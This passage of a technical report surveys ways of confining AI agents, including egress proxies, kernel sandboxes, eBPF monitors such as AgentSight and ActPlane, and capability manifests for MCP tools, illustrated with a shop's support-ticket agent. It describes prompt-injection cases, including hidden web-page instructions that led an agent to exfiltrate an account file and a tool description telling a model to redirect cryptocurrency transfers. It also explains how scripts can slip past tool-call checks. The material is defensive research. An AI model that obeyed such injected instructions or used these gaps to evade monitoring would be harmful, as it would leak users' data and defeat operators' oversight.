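Narrower rules usually require the proxy to decrypt traffic, which exposes the data to it. Freestyle warns that its method gives the proxy's machine access to unencrypted credentials, cookies and message contents. In the kettle example, that includes the customer's name, address and complaint. If the proxy logs whole requests, the shop has another copy of its customers' data, which anyone who breaks into the proxy can read.

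Operators can reduce this exposure by decrypting less traffic. Vercel's firewall decrypts traffic only for domains whose rules require it, and Microsoft recommends the lowest level of inspection that supports the operator's rules. The shop might decrypt traffic to the payment and translation services, where it needs to check the contents, and leave other approved traffic encrypted.

Decryption can also break programs that don't trust the proxy's certificate. Cloudflare installs the certificate in the usual places and configures common tools such as Git and Python's web library, but calls this a best effort. Vercel notes that an application with its own list of trusted certificates may need manual changes. A program that accepts only one certificate for a service will refuse the connection.

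Protocols other than HTTP need separate handling. Cloudflare's outbound Workers receive only web traffic. Vercel can restrict connections to a Postgres database by host name, but it can't add credentials to them, so the database password has to stay in the sandbox.

### Which of the five effects the proxy catches

The proxy stops the usage report, effect (b), and the update check, effect (c), if both programs run behind it and their destinations are not on the allow-list. The shop doesn't need to know in advance that either program sends anything. A proxy that checks only host names is enough, unless the file-writing tool's developer collects reports through a service the shop has approved for something else. The log may not show which tool call led to the attempt, since Microsoft's version, for example, records the host, the time and the decision.

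Anthropic moved Cowork's local MCP servers out of the virtual machine, partly because some of them have to work with other programs on the user's computer. The virtual machine's network controls would not cover a file-writing tool installed this way, so it could send out its report unless something else blocked it.

The proxy can apply the same refund limits (effect (a)) to every program on the machine, including a script that bypasses the refund tool. It has to read the request's body to check the amount and the account. If it checked only the host before injecting the credential, it would add the shop's key to fraudulent refunds as well as proper ones. Claw Patrol can also hold a request until a person approves it, so the shop could keep its employee's approval step at the proxy.

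The early email, effect (d), goes to an approved email service, so a check of the host lets it through. Deno uses Claw Patrol to hold its support agent's draft replies until a language model has checked their tone and format and a person has then approved or edited them. The same setup would delay the shop's email, as long as the email is sent in a form the proxy can read and the reviewer knows the refund is still undecided.

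The shop's proxy cannot stop the onward transfer, effect (e), because the transfer starts on the translation company's server. The shop can again only withhold or trim the ticket. Anthropic points out that a remote tool can change its behavior at any time after the operator has approved it, so testing the tool beforehand gives limited assurance.

A proxy also cannot detect effects that stay on the machine. The image program could overwrite the shop's order records without sending anything over the network.

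## Confinement by the operating system

If the image program overwrites the shop's order records, it sends nothing over the network, but it still has to go through the operating system. An ordinary program cannot write directly to a disk or a network card. It makes a system call, a request to the kernel (the core of the operating system), and the kernel does the work or returns an error. The Linux manual page *syscalls(2)* describes the system call as the fundamental interface between applications and the kernel.

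The image program's update check involves a series of these calls. The framework makes a system call to start a shell, and the shell makes another to start the image program. The image program then calls `connect` to reach the update server and later `open` to read the photograph. The sequence is the same whichever framework the shop uses, and whether the code came from the model, a tool's author or an unread package. *ClawLess* (2026), a design for confining agents, puts its checks at this level because even a highly autonomous agent needs system calls for files, connections and processes. The kernel is therefore the lowest point at which a check can catch an effect of software on the shop's own machines.

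However, the check has to cover every system call, because Linux keeps older calls alongside newer ones that do almost the same thing, such as `open` and `openat`. ClawLess maps each call to the permissions it requires, which sometimes also depend on the call's arguments.

### Sandboxes, containers and virtual machines

A process sandbox is a set of limits that the kernel enforces on a program and everything it starts, such as letting them write to only one folder. A container gives a group of programs its own view of the files, processes and network, but shares the host machine's kernel. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel. Software called a hypervisor separates it from the host. eBPF is a Linux technology for loading small programs into the running kernel, where they can record or refuse events such as system calls.

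Containers share a kernel, so a bug in that kernel affects all of them (*Tracekit Box*, 2026). Code in a virtual machine would have to defeat the hypervisor to reach the host. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) ranks containers below microVMs, which are stripped-down virtual machines that start quickly. It does not rank microVMs against a strict process sandbox, because the order depends on the attacks the operator expects.

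gVisor, a system from Google, adds a second barrier to containers by intercepting their system calls with a substitute kernel. *Caging the Agents* (2026), a security design for agents in healthcare, reports that this adds 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new connection and makes sequential file reads 20% to 40% slower. Since the model takes 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to respond, users would hardly notice.

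Many people still run agents without any of these barriers. In a survey by Prasakis, fewer than 40% of the 68 people who used coding agents ran them in a sandbox. He treats the result as an informal signal because the sample was small and he recruited respondents through his own contacts, a startup community in Zurich and his university.

### Anthropic's three boundaries

In May 2026, Anthropic described a different boundary for each of three products. Code that Claude runs in the claude.ai chat service stays on Anthropic's servers. Claude Code works on a developer's machine. Claude Cowork was designed for office workers who may not be able to judge a shell command.

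| | claude.ai | Claude Code | Claude Cowork, first design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | gVisor container on Anthropic's servers | Process sandbox on the user's machine | Virtual machine on the user's machine |
| What is inside | Code that Claude runs | Shell commands and the programs they start | The whole agent, including its loop |
| Access to the user's files | None | Can read files, but write only in the workspace folder | The chosen workspace folder and the `.claude` settings folder |
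| The user's credentials | On the user's machine, out of reach | On the same machine, readable unless the settings block them | In the host's keychain, while the virtual machine gets a limited token for each session |
| What remains exposed | Anthropic's servers and other customers' data, if the container fails | Readable files, the workspace, and tools outside the sandbox | The workspace, and services that the user connects |

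The Claude Code sandbox also denies network access by default. A process outside the sandbox decides whether to apply the sandbox to each command, so a mistaken approval can let a command run without it. Cowork's first design had no component that could exempt a command in this way. Two of its six isolation mechanisms operated outside the virtual machine's kernel, so they would keep working even if the agent gained full control inside the virtual machine.

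These designs limit the damage but don't prevent mistakes within the permitted area. An agent in Cowork's virtual machine could still ruin every file in the workspace. Anthropic therefore lets users mount a folder as read-only, as writable, or as writable without permission to delete. The shop could mount its order records as read-only and give the image program a separate folder for its output.

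### Why parts of Cowork left the virtual machine

Cowork used to run the whole agent inside the virtual machine, so the agent could not respond to the user if the virtual machine failed to start. Anthropic moved the agent loop to the host and kept code execution inside the virtual machine. The agent can now help diagnose the problem when the virtual machine fails.

Anthropic says that this change had little effect on security, because the virtual machine still controls the files and network connections of the code that the agent runs. That is true for shell commands, but the local MCP servers that moved out of the virtual machine lost this protection. They needed access to programs on the host, and inside the virtual machine they had been harder to audit and had broken when it was updated. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview* says that the loop, file access in connected folders,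 web fetches and local MCP servers that come with plugins now run directly on the user's device in a local session. An "application-layer permission system" controls their access. For these actions, Cowork has replaced a boundary around the whole agent with checks in the application, which are closer to a wrapper.

By October 2026, Cowork ran in the cloud by default. The agent loop and code execution were together again, in a temporary sandbox on Anthropic's servers. Cloud sessions request local files through the desktop application, which limits access to connected folders. Local MCP servers do not run in these sessions. This arrangement protects the user's device better, but Anthropic's servers process any local files the agent opens.

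### Isolation that hides the agent

Many companies install endpoint detection and response (EDR) software on employees' computers to watch for suspicious activity. Security teams evaluating Cowork asked why their EDR couldn't see inside it. The virtual machine that confined the agent also hid its actions from the customer, because the EDR could detect only a single process and not what was happening inside it.

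Anthropic at first offered event logs that administrators could retrieve afterwards, and acknowledged that this wasn't live monitoring. It also said on an earlier help page that audit logs and the Compliance API, an interface for retrieving activity records, did not include Cowork. The Compliance API now includes it. Companies can also stream events from local and cloud sessions to their own monitoring tools, according to Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry*.

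EDR still cannot inspect the virtual machine or a cloud session. The exported events help with investigations, but they come from the vendor's software, so the customer has no independent record to compare them with. If the customer ran its own virtual machine, it could install monitoring software inside it.

### The semantic gap

Even if the kernel can observe everything on the machine, it has little information about the purpose of an action. When the file-writing tool saves a note, the kernel receives a request to write bytes to a file. It would receive the same kind of request if the tool saved a stolen customer list. Researchers call this distance between low-level events and their purpose the semantic gap. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) gives the example of a process that exists to serve a customer-support request, a purpose the kernel does not recognize.

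*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, Nvidia and several universities, compares agents with web browsers. The kernel can restrict which folders a browser writes to, while the browser controls which cookies go to which website. Each layer applies the rules it has enough information to apply. An agent, however, goes straight from a general instruction to commands and tool calls, with no established layers in between where an operator could set rules.

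Tools that run as functions inside the framework share a process, so a kernel rule that lets this process contact the payment service for the refund function gives the email function the same access. The shop can set separate limits only if it runs the tools as separate processes.

One response is to use the kernel only for rules that need no context. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management(AARM)* (2026), a specification for checking agents' actions, recommends eBPF as a backstop to enforce fixed bans on addresses, files and system calls, beneath checks on tool calls. *AgentKernel* (2026) connects the two levels more closely by first examining the tool call, then listing what the tool needs and having eBPF restrict the tool to that list while it runs.

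### AgentSight: linking a connection to a prompt

Another response is to record both sides and match them. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, describe a monitoring program that does this without changes to the framework:

1. An eBPF program attaches to the encryption library on the agent's machine and copies the model's prompts and replies in readable form.
2. Another eBPF program records when the agent, or any process descended from it, starts a program, opens a file or makes a connection.
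3. AgentSight links the two records. It traces which process started which, looks for events within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a reply, and compares file names, addresses and commands in the reply with the arguments of system calls.
4. A second language model reads the combined record and reports suspicious behavior.

In the kettle example, this could supply the connection missing from the shop's logs. The record would link the ticket to the model's shell command, the command to the image program, and the program to the update server. It would also show that the server's address appeared nowhere in the model's reply.

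Zheng and colleagues staged an attack by hiding instructions in a web page for an agent that was building a program. The agent followed them and sent a system file with account information to a collection server. AgentSight condensed 521 events into 37, and the second model identified the attack. This shows that the method can work, but one staged attack is not enough to estimate how often it detects attacks or raises false alarms. Monitoring slowed the agent by 0.4% to 4.9% in three programming tasks, with an average of 2.9%.

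AgentSight does not block anything, so the data may have left before the second model has read the record. The record also contains whole prompts, so the shop would have to protect it as carefully as the logs of a proxy that decrypts traffic.

### ActPlane: rules that span several events

ActPlane, which Zheng and colleagues published in June 2026, can stop an action as well as trace it. Its rules can depend on what happened earlier, which ordinary process sandboxes don't take into account. Take the earlier example of a project that requires tests before each commit:

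1. ActPlane loads the rule into the kernel before the agent starts, and labels the agent's process. Every process that the agent starts inherits the label.
2. The agent edits the source code. From now on, a commit requires a successful test run that is more recent than this edit.
3. The agent writes a script that contains the commit command and runs it by name.
4. The script starts Git. ActPlane detects a commit by a labeled process without a recent successful test, and terminates Git.
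5. The agent receives the explanation stored with the rule, which is to run the tests before committing. The model can then run them and try again.

A plain sandbox would return an error code at step 4, with no indication of which rule applied or how to comply.

Labels can also follow data. A process that reads a file of passwords acquires that file's label and passes it on to the files it writes and the processes that read them. The shop could label its customer database and block outside connections by any process that carries the label. Labels only accumulate, so a long-running agent may end up with so many that it can do very little. Starting a fresh subprocess clears them.

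Each rule specifies what happens when it matches. "Notify" sends a message and lets the action continue, "block" prevents the action, and "kill" terminates the process after the action. For an outgoing connection or a deletion, the shop would need "block", because "kill" may come too late.

ActPlane also lets the agent write rules. Zheng and colleagues found that 74% of the rules a computer could check were incomplete without knowledge of the project or task, such as which command runs the tests, and the agent usually has that knowledge. The agent's own rules help it avoid honest mistakes. Only rules loaded before the agent started, which it cannot remove or weaken, protect against an agent that an attacker controls.

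### How well ActPlane works

The method targets 607 of the 1,361 policies (45%) that Zheng and colleagues collected. Another 38% require checking a file's contents, and 17% concern matters such as tone or reasoning. A language model translated all 607 into rules that ActPlane could load. That shows the rule language is expressive enough, but a rule can load without errors and still be too broad or too narrow.

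The researchers tested the rules on 190 examples of coding work, 114 of which broke a rule. ActPlane produced the right outcome in 75.8% of the examples, while three kinds of checks on tool calls did so in between 45% and 49%. Most of the difference came from violations hidden inside scripts and other programs, which the researchers had included deliberately because earlier benchmarks tested only tool calls. The gap would therefore be smaller for an agent that rarely writes scripts.

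ActPlane resolved 86 of the 114 violations when it explained its refusals, but only 27 when it refused without explanation. It detected nearly as many violations without explanations, but the agent often failed to correct its course. ActPlane also intervened wrongly in 18 of the 76 harmless examples, nearly always because a rule was too broad. Anyone adopting it would need to test their rules on ordinary work before enforcing them.

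A second test used OpenAgentSafety, a set of 361 workplace tasks designed to lead an agent into unsafe actions such as leaking credentials or tampering with financial records. Without ActPlane, 106 tasks ended unsafely. ActPlane stopped the unsafe action in 78 of these, or 74%. The remaining 28 involved harmful messages, harmful file contents, or changes inside a separate service such as a database. ActPlane also intervened in 16% of the tasks that had been safe without it.

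The 74% probably overstates the protection against hidden effects. A language model wrote each task's rules from the task description, which often named the files or commands involved. But nothing in the customer's message about her kettle would prompt anyone to write a rule against the usage report.

ActPlane causes a modest slowdown. It added 1.9% to the running time of a recorded agent session with 32 rules loaded, and up to 8.4% to that of a demanding software build with 100 rules. No rule was triggered in these measurements, so they exclude the time an agent spends correcting its work after a refusal.

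### Grimlock: forcing traffic through a guard

*Grimlock* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a design from the games company Roblox, uses eBPF more narrowly, to redirect all traffic entering or leaving an agent's sandbox to a guard proxy. This works even if the agent's code opens its own connections. An egress proxy depends on all outgoing traffic passing through it, and here the kernel enforces that.

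Grimlock is mainly meant for agents that communicate across machines. The guards at both ends set up an encrypted connection and verify what software is running at the other end. They then issue a short-lived token that lists what the sending agent may do and works only on that connection. The receiving guard checks the token before it passes the message on. The May 2026 paper is a short design description without measurements, so it doesn't show how much delay Grimlock adds or how well Grimlock withstands attacks.

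### What the settings leave outside

All these barriers apply only to what the operator puts behind them. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* explains that Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers shell commands but not MCP servers or hooks (commands that run automatically at certain points in a session). Those run on the host without the sandbox's limits. A separate package, the sandbox runtime, puts the whole Claude Code process and its tools behind one boundary. Operators therefore need to know which of the two they are using.

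Anthropic warns that a clean start does not prove that the runtime loaded the operator's own settings. The runtime will not start if the settings file contains an error, but if the file is missing, it starts with safe defaults that block the network and allow writing to very few folders.

Making a policy too permissive is the more dangerous mistake. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists administrators who do this among the human weak points that a design has to allow for. If an overly broad folder is mounted as writable, an agent can damage everything in it, and neither a stronger hypervisor nor a separate kernel would prevent this. Network access has the same problem, as the leak through Anthropic's own approved service showed.

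A sandbox also does not change what the framework sends to the model. If the model runs on a provider's servers, the customer's ticket still goes there.

### The support ticket on a confined machine

The operating system cannot check the refund, effect (a), because the refund tool normally encrypts the account and amount before handing its request to the kernel. But the shop can run the refund tool in its own container and allow only that container to reach the payment service. A script elsewhere on the machine then cannot issue refunds even if it finds the key, and a wrapper or gateway around the tool can check every refund.

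Running the file-writing tool in a sandbox with one writable folder and no network access stops the usage report, effect (b), even if the tool's developer collects reports through a service that the shop has approved for other programs. A sandbox that covers only shell commands does not stop the report, because the tool is an MCP server and runs outside that sandbox.

A shell sandbox works well against the image program's update check, effect (c). The program inherits the limits of the shell that started it, so the kernel blocks the connection. The program also cannot overwrite the shop's order records if the shop has mounted them as read-only or left them out of the sandbox. The program might not run without its update check, but the shop would notice and could look for another one.

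The kernel can't distinguish the early email, effect (d), from any other permitted connection to the email service. ActPlane could allow the connection only after a specified event, but the employee's decision would have to trigger an event that the kernel can observe, such as the start of a small approval program. The shop would also have to link that event to the right ticket. Otherwise, approving one customer's refund could allow an email to another customer.

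The onward transfer, effect (e), happens under the translation company's operating system, which the shop's kernel cannot control. The shop's kernel can block the connection to the translation tool, but it cannot trim the ticket because the framework encrypts the text before sending it.

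## Declaring capabilities before the agent runs

To confine the file-writing tool, the shop must know which folder the tool needs and whether it needs the network. The tool's developer could supply this information in a manifest, a machine-readable list of the resources a tool or agent may use, written before the run. The shop could read the manifest before installing the tool, and software could turn the manifest into sandbox settings.

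### What a manifest contains

Manifests for agents have no agreed format. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Clawed and Dangerous*, reviewed 50 papers on agent security and related engineering. They list a common manifest format and signed tool descriptions among the standards that nobody has specified yet. They also recommend permissions that software can check, with a limited scope and lifetime. A manifest for the shop's file-writing tool might look like this:

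```json
{
  "tool": "save_note",
  "publisher": "notes-tool.example",
  "version": "1.4.2",
  "code_fingerprint": "sha256:9f2c...",
  "capabilities": [
    {
      "name": "mcp.ac.filesystem.write",
      "scope": "/srv/support/notes"
    }
  ],
  "expires": "2027-03-31",
  "signature": "MEUCIQ..."
}
```

The developer supplies the tool's identity, its version, a fingerprint of its code and the capability it needs, which is writing files. The shop adds its own folder and an expiry date, after which it must review the tool again. The shop then signs the manifest so the sandbox software can detect any later change. The developer can also sign its part to show the shop who issued it.

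The signatures don't guarantee that the manifest is accurate or complete. This tool also sends a usage report to its developer, effect (b), but the manifest doesn't mention the network.

How much the omission matters depends on whether the declaration is a hint, a contract or an enforced limit. A hint helps the operator or the agent's software make a decision, but nothing stops the tool if the hint is false. A contract sets rules for another party, and a breach gives the rule-maker a reason to respond, for example by blocking the offender. With an enforced limit, software refuses everything the manifest doesn't list.

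### MCP's tool annotations are hints

An MCP server can attach annotations to a tool's definition. Besides a display title, there are four yes-or-no hints:

| Annotation | What it describes | Assumed if missing |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing in its environment | No |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool's changes may destroy something, not just add to it | Yes |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call is safe | No |
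| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside parties, such as websites | Yes |

The defaults assume the worst case. The specification requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, a page for C# programmers, adds that clients should never base decisions about tool use on annotations from untrusted servers. The Model Context Protocol announcement of the July 2026 specification mentions no change to the annotations.

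When the project first discussed these hints, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how a client could use a flag that it can't trust. There are a few cases where it can. A company that runs its own internal servers can let its agents skip confirmation for read-only tools. A policy engine can combine the hints with other evidence, for instance to block outside communication once a session has read private data. A client can also sensibly ask for confirmation when an unknown server marks a tool as destructive, because a false warning does little harm. Trusting a read-only mark from such a server is dangerous, because the tool may delete files anyway.

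Few clients make much use of the annotations. Model Context Protocol reported in March 2026 that many servers omit them and that clients differ in how strictly they apply the cautious defaults. No client displayed them in its approval prompts. The closest thing in production was GitHub's read-only mode, which about 17% of users had turned on. According to Model Context Protocol, an interest group is now considering six proposals for changes and whether a tool's results should also carry annotations.

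More annotations would help clients ask better questions, but they wouldn't stop the usage report. The project recommends network controls or a sandbox for anyone who needs a guarantee that a tool can't leak data.

### A contract between websites and agents

Website owners can also declare what they allow agents to do. Marro, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Manifests for Web Agents*, proposed a file called `agent-permissions.json` in January 2026. Suppose the shop's agent books a courier through a delivery company's website. Before acting, it would fetch the file from a fixed address on the site. The file starts with information about its version and author, followed by up to three kinds of content:

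- **Resource rules** concern buttons, links and forms. The delivery company could let agents request prices freely but require a person's confirmation before they click "Pay". A rule can also set a rate limit, such as ten clicks an hour.
- **Action guidelines** are instructions in ordinary language, such as a ban on sending direct messages to users.
- **API references** direct agents to a better interface than the web page, for example an MCP server.

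The format deliberately doesn't prescribe enforcement, because many small websites couldn't run the necessary systems and enforcement methods change faster than a standard should. Marro and colleagues describe the file as an "explicit contract" that a site can enforce however it likes. A site that now blocks all automated visitors could instead block only those that break its published rules.

An agent framework can enforce the resource rules itself. The researchers' Python library can check each click against the file before the browser carries it out, acting as a wrapper for web pages. The action guidelines go into the prompt, so the model may misinterpret them or fail to follow them. A hostile site could also use them for prompt injection, and Marro and colleagues advise that frameworks treat the file as untrusted text.

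The format is modeled on `robots.txt`, a file that has told web crawlers since 1994 which pages to avoid. The major search engines follow it, but programs that collect as much data as possible often don't. That is encouraging for deliveries, where both companies want the booking to succeed. But the only evidence so far is two prototypes (the library and a program that generates the files), so it is unclear how many websites and frameworks will adopt the format.

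The contract protects the delivery company from the shop's agent. It does nothing to protect the shop from its own tools.

### AgentBound enforces the manifest

AgentBound, which Bühler and colleagues published in the proceedings of the software engineering conference FSE in July 2026, limits each MCP server to the capabilities declared in its manifest. Its AgentBox program starts each server in its own container with no privileges.

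The manifest uses a vocabulary of 18 capabilities, such as reading files, running commands, making outgoing connections and using the camera. To create this vocabulary, the researchers collected 16 uses of agents from the literature and matched them to the permissions in Android, Google's phone system. They removed permissions that only make sense on a phone, such as access to body sensors, merged some others, and added a few for desktop computers.

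These capabilities are generic, so "write files" doesn't specify a folder. The narrower permission comes when the server starts. With the shop's file-writing tool, it would work like this:

1. The developer's manifest lists one capability, writing files.
2. The agent's software asks the shop which folder the tool may use. An employee chooses the notes folder and approves it.
3. AgentBox starts the container. The notes folder is the only one of the shop's folders that the tool can reach, and the firewall allows no outgoing connections.
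4. The tool saves the note. It then tries to send its usage report, and the firewall blocks it.
5. If the agent later requests a permission that the manifest doesn't cover, such as network access, AgentBox aborts the run.

The developer can list permissions that never change in the manifest, such as the exact web address a weather tool needs. When a tool needs a different permission each time, such as access to a different folder, the user has to approve it on every run.

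If a tool's manifest omits network access, the tool therefore cannot send the report, whereas an inaccurate hint would only hide the report from the shop.

The implementation has some gaps. AgentBox downloads and installs the server's package before it closes the firewall, so an installation script can briefly use the network freely. It also converts approved host names into IP addresses, so the firewall would allow connections to any other website at the same address. AgentBox can currently grant only full access or none to devices such as the camera.

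### Generating manifests for existing servers

Thousands of MCP servers have no manifest, so Bühler and colleagues had language models write manifests for them. One model read a server's code and documentation and produced five drafts, which a stronger model merged. They did this for 296 of the 300 most-starred MCP servers on GitHub, because they couldn't get usable copies of the other four. Generating all the manifests twice, once with AgentBound's vocabulary and once with Android's, cost about $99.

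They then sent manifests to the developers of 96 servers and asked whether they were correct and complete:

| Response | Servers |
|---|---|
| No answer | 71 |
| Accepted as correct | 17 |
| Rejected as inaccurate | 4 |
| Still under discussion | 4 |

The paper's headline figure is that 80.9% of the manifests were correct without changes, or 17 of the 21 that developers either accepted or rejected. Only 25 of the 96 developers answered, and they may not be typical.

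The developers who answered also reported no missing capabilities, but some of them may not have looked closely. Two of the researchers wrote manifests by hand for 48 of the same 96 servers, and 20 of the generated manifests differed from theirs. Those 20 had 29 differences in total, 23 of which were capabilities the generator had left out.

Bühler and colleagues prefer to count individual decisions, and the generated and handwritten manifests agreed on about 96% of them. However, most servers need only a few capabilities, so most of these decisions are an easy "no". The number of manifests that matched exactly, 28 out of 48, is a better guide for an operator, since one missing capability can stop a tool from working. The generator produces a useful first draft, but somebody still has to check it.

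### Tests on malicious servers

The researchers first wrote a server that tried to steal a private key for logging in to other computers. Without AgentBox, it succeeded. When AgentBox blocked the network, the server could read the key but not send it. When AgentBox also restricted file access, the server couldn't read the key.

In a test with 14 malicious servers from two public collections, AgentBox blocked the attacks by eight and missed those by five. The remaining server combined several attacks, and AgentBox stopped only the ones that used system resources.

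One of the servers AgentBox contained was a fake Google Maps tool. Its code assembled an attacker's address from a list of character codes, so a person searching the code for suspicious addresses would not have found it. AgentBox could contain the server without finding the address because the manifest allowed connections only to Google's map service.

AgentBox added an average of 0.6 milliseconds to common operations on a Mac and 0.29 on a Linux machine. Starting a server took roughly 90 to 430 milliseconds longer. An agent usually starts each server once and then calls it many times, so users would hardly notice the delay.

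The security tests are limited because none of the malicious servers came with a manifest from its attacker. The researchers used manifests generated from the harmless originals for one collection and wrote them by hand for the other. But they intend developers to supply manifests with their servers, so an attacker would declare whatever the attack needs. The shop would then have to notice that a map tool doesn't need to read the shop's files.

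### Misuse within the declared permissions

Two of the missed attacks show what a manifest can't cover. In the first, the description of a server that tells the time included an extra instruction for the model to redirect all cryptocurrency transfers to a "privacy proxy". The time server didn't need any additional permissions. If the model followed the instruction, a separate, legitimate wallet server would make a transfer that its own manifest permitted, but to the wrong recipient.

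In the second, an attacker could insert database commands into a text field of a server for the messaging service WeChat. The server can't work without its database, so its manifest has to allow access to it.

The shop's refund tool has the same weakness, because a refund to a stranger uses the same permitted connection to the payment service as a proper one. The shop still needs a wrapper or gateway that checks the account and the amount.

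### Checking a declaration against the code

A false declaration is less dangerous if the operator can compare it with what the code does. Adam and colleagues, at Brown University, proposed a way to do this in April 2026. They tried it on a real MCP server for programmers, written in the language Rust, after adding to its file-writing tool the hidden statistics on which the shop's usage report is based. Their design would handle that report as follows:

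1. **Static analysis.** A program examines every path that the tool's code could take, without running it. It finds the instruction that writes the file. It also follows the code into the statistics module and finds one that writes to a network connection.
2. **Synopsis.** The analysis produces a short list of effects. The path given to the tool can influence a file write, and the content can influence both a file write and a network write. The hidden report is now on the list.
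3. **Client-side decision.** The server sends the synopsis to the shop's agent, where a policy engine checks it before every call. In the researchers' sample policy, network writes are acceptable in general but not in a session with sensitive data. The customer's ticket contains her address, so the engine refuses the call and no code in the tool runs.

The shop would then know why its notes aren't being saved and could ask the developer to remove the report. But the synopsis is coarse and would look the same whether the tool sent the note's length or its whole text.

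Static analysis can't determine where a tool will write a file when the model supplies the path. It has to assume that the tool could write anywhere, so a careful policy would refuse every call. Adam and colleagues therefore add small sandboxes inside the tool. The developer replaces the ordinary instruction for writing a file with one that first checks the path against a list of permitted folders, which the client sends with each call. A second analysis verifies that no effect bypasses its sandbox and that the tool can't alter the list before it reaches the check.

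AgentBox applies one set of permissions to a whole server. The sandboxes inside the tool can apply different rules to each call, even when two customers' tickets arrive at the same time.

### A preliminary test on one server

The researchers compared four setups on three scenarios, each with a harmless and a harmful version. The first scenario used the hidden statistics. In the second, the agent saved a file, choosing the wrong folder in the harmful version. In the third, the agent published a project, which contained a secret key in the harmful version.

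| Protection | Harmless versions allowed | Harmful versions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| One sandbox around the server, with fixed rules | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Static analysis alone | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Static analysis and sandboxes inside the tool | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Static analysis alone caught the hidden statistics. The sandboxes were needed to let the agent save a file in the right folder. They could also hide the file containing the secret key, so the rest of the project could still go online.

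This is more a demonstration than a measurement, since it replays recorded sessions on a single server in scenarios the researchers chose. The sandbox around the server left the network open, and a stricter sandbox would also have blocked the statistics. The prototype also relied on an "oracle" that supplied the right policy for each request. Anyone deploying it would have to write those policies or trust a model to write them.

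Effects are relatively easy to trace in Rust, but Adam and colleagues expect the analysis to reject more harmless calls in languages like JavaScript and Python. Those two languages account for 93.3% of MCP servers, according to a figure that Bühler and colleagues cite. The analysis also can't follow a tool into a shell command, a database or another company's web service.

### Linking the analysis to the running program

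A synopsis is only useful if it describes the program that is actually running. For a local tool, the shop can compare the program's fingerprint with that of the version it analyzed. It can't do this for the translation tool, which runs on its author's servers. Adam and colleagues consider remote attestation necessary here. It would work roughly like this:

1. When the tool starts, secure hardware in the author's server computes a fingerprint of the program.
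2. The hardware signs the fingerprint with a key that the tool's author cannot extract.
3. The shop's software checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the analyzed program. If they differ, it refuses to use the tool.

Attestation proves which program is running but not that it is harmless. It also requires the program's author to cooperate, and a company with proprietary code may not want anyone to analyze it. The Brown prototype consists of an analyzer, a sandbox library and a modified client. It doesn't include attestation, so the test provides no evidence about how well attestation would work.

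The design would also need some adjustment for the current version of MCP. In the Brown design, the server sends its synopsis when it connects. The July 2026 version removed the opening exchange between client and server, and any request may now reach any of a provider's machines, so the shop would need assurance about each machine.

The design mainly protects against careless developers who forget to mention an effect or misunderstand a library. It doesn't cover tampering with the server's operating system or hardware.

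### Tools that change after approval

A manifest describes a tool at one point in time. For local tools, Anthropic advises operators to read the code and pin the version, so that they keep using the version they checked, but operators can't do this with a remote tool.

The operator can pin the tool's definition. The agent's software stores the name, description, schema and annotations when the operator approves the tool, and compares them with what the server sends later. If anything differs, the software stops using the tool until someone reviews the change.

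In one attack from AgentBound's tests, a weather tool behaved normally for three calls, and then its description changed to include an instruction to read a system file and collect access keys. AgentBox blocked the attack by restricting access to the file, but comparing the two descriptions would have revealed it earlier.

The July 2026 version of MCP should make such comparisons easier. Servers now return their tools in a fixed order, and the list no longer varies between connections (Model Context Protocol, 2026), so a difference is more likely to mean that the provider has changed something. Servers also specify how long clients may reuse each list. A client that reuses a list will notice changes later, but until then the model won't receive a poisoned new description.

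Pinning a tool's definition can't detect new behavior behind the same interface. The translation tool could start sending tickets to a different company without changing its name, description or schema. Attestation would detect the change because the new program has a different fingerprint. The shop would then have to analyze the program again, as it would after every harmless update, including urgent security fixes.

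For local tools, an enforced limit is less work because it still applies whatever a new version does. If an update made a tool with no network access try to send usage reports, the attempt would fail even if nobody had reviewed the update.

Anthropic recommends testing remote tools with fake data first if they are not in its reviewed directory. The manifest also sets an expiry date, after which the shop must review the tool again.

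### Declarations that are too broad

Developers have a reason to declare too much. Users complain when a missing permission makes the tool fail, but nobody notices an unnecessary one.

Android at first showed users a list of permissions when they installed an app, and they had to accept the whole list or not install it. Since 2015, apps have had to ask for sensitive permissions while running, so a user can refuse access to the camera and still use the app. AgentBound's run-time permissions follow the same idea.

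Broad permission categories are still a weakness. In the generated manifests, 83% of the servers needed outgoing network access, 80% read environment variables (settings that often contain access keys) and 74% read files. When Bühler and colleagues used Android's own vocabulary, 90.5% of the servers needed its internet permission. A permission that nearly every tool requests does little to help the shop tell a good tool from a bad one. The shop learns more from the specific addresses, variables and folders a tool needs.

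Among the developers who criticized their manifests, one wanted access limited to the specific environment variables the server uses. AgentBound applies this limit when the server starts, but the generic manifest doesn't show it. Another said his server didn't need to read files, because it only contacted web services. Others suggested separating required capabilities from optional ones, so an operator could refuse the optional ones without breaking the tool.

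Asking at run time works only if people consider their answers. Anthropic found that users of Claude Code approved about 93% of permission prompts and paid less attention as the number of prompts grew. An employee who must choose a folder for every run may soon accept whatever the software suggests.

A manifest is therefore best treated as a request. The shop can start with fewer permissions than the developer asked for, try the tool on ordinary work, and add only what it needs. It can also leave out tools that a task doesn't need. Researchers have barely measured how much this would help in practice. Chen and colleagues examined ten benchmarks for agent security, and none tested whether tools exceed their declared scope.

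### The support ticket with declared capabilities

A manifest can limit the refund tool to the payment service, so the tool can't read the shop's files or contact anyone else. But the manifest can't ensure that the refund itself, effect (a), goes to the right customer for the right amount.

Declarations help most with the usage report, effect (b). AgentBox blocks the report if the manifest doesn't include network access or the shop refuses to grant it. But if the tool has a legitimate reason to contact its developer's server, such as backing up notes, the report can use the same connection. The Brown design would reveal the network write before the first call if the analysis supports the tool's language.

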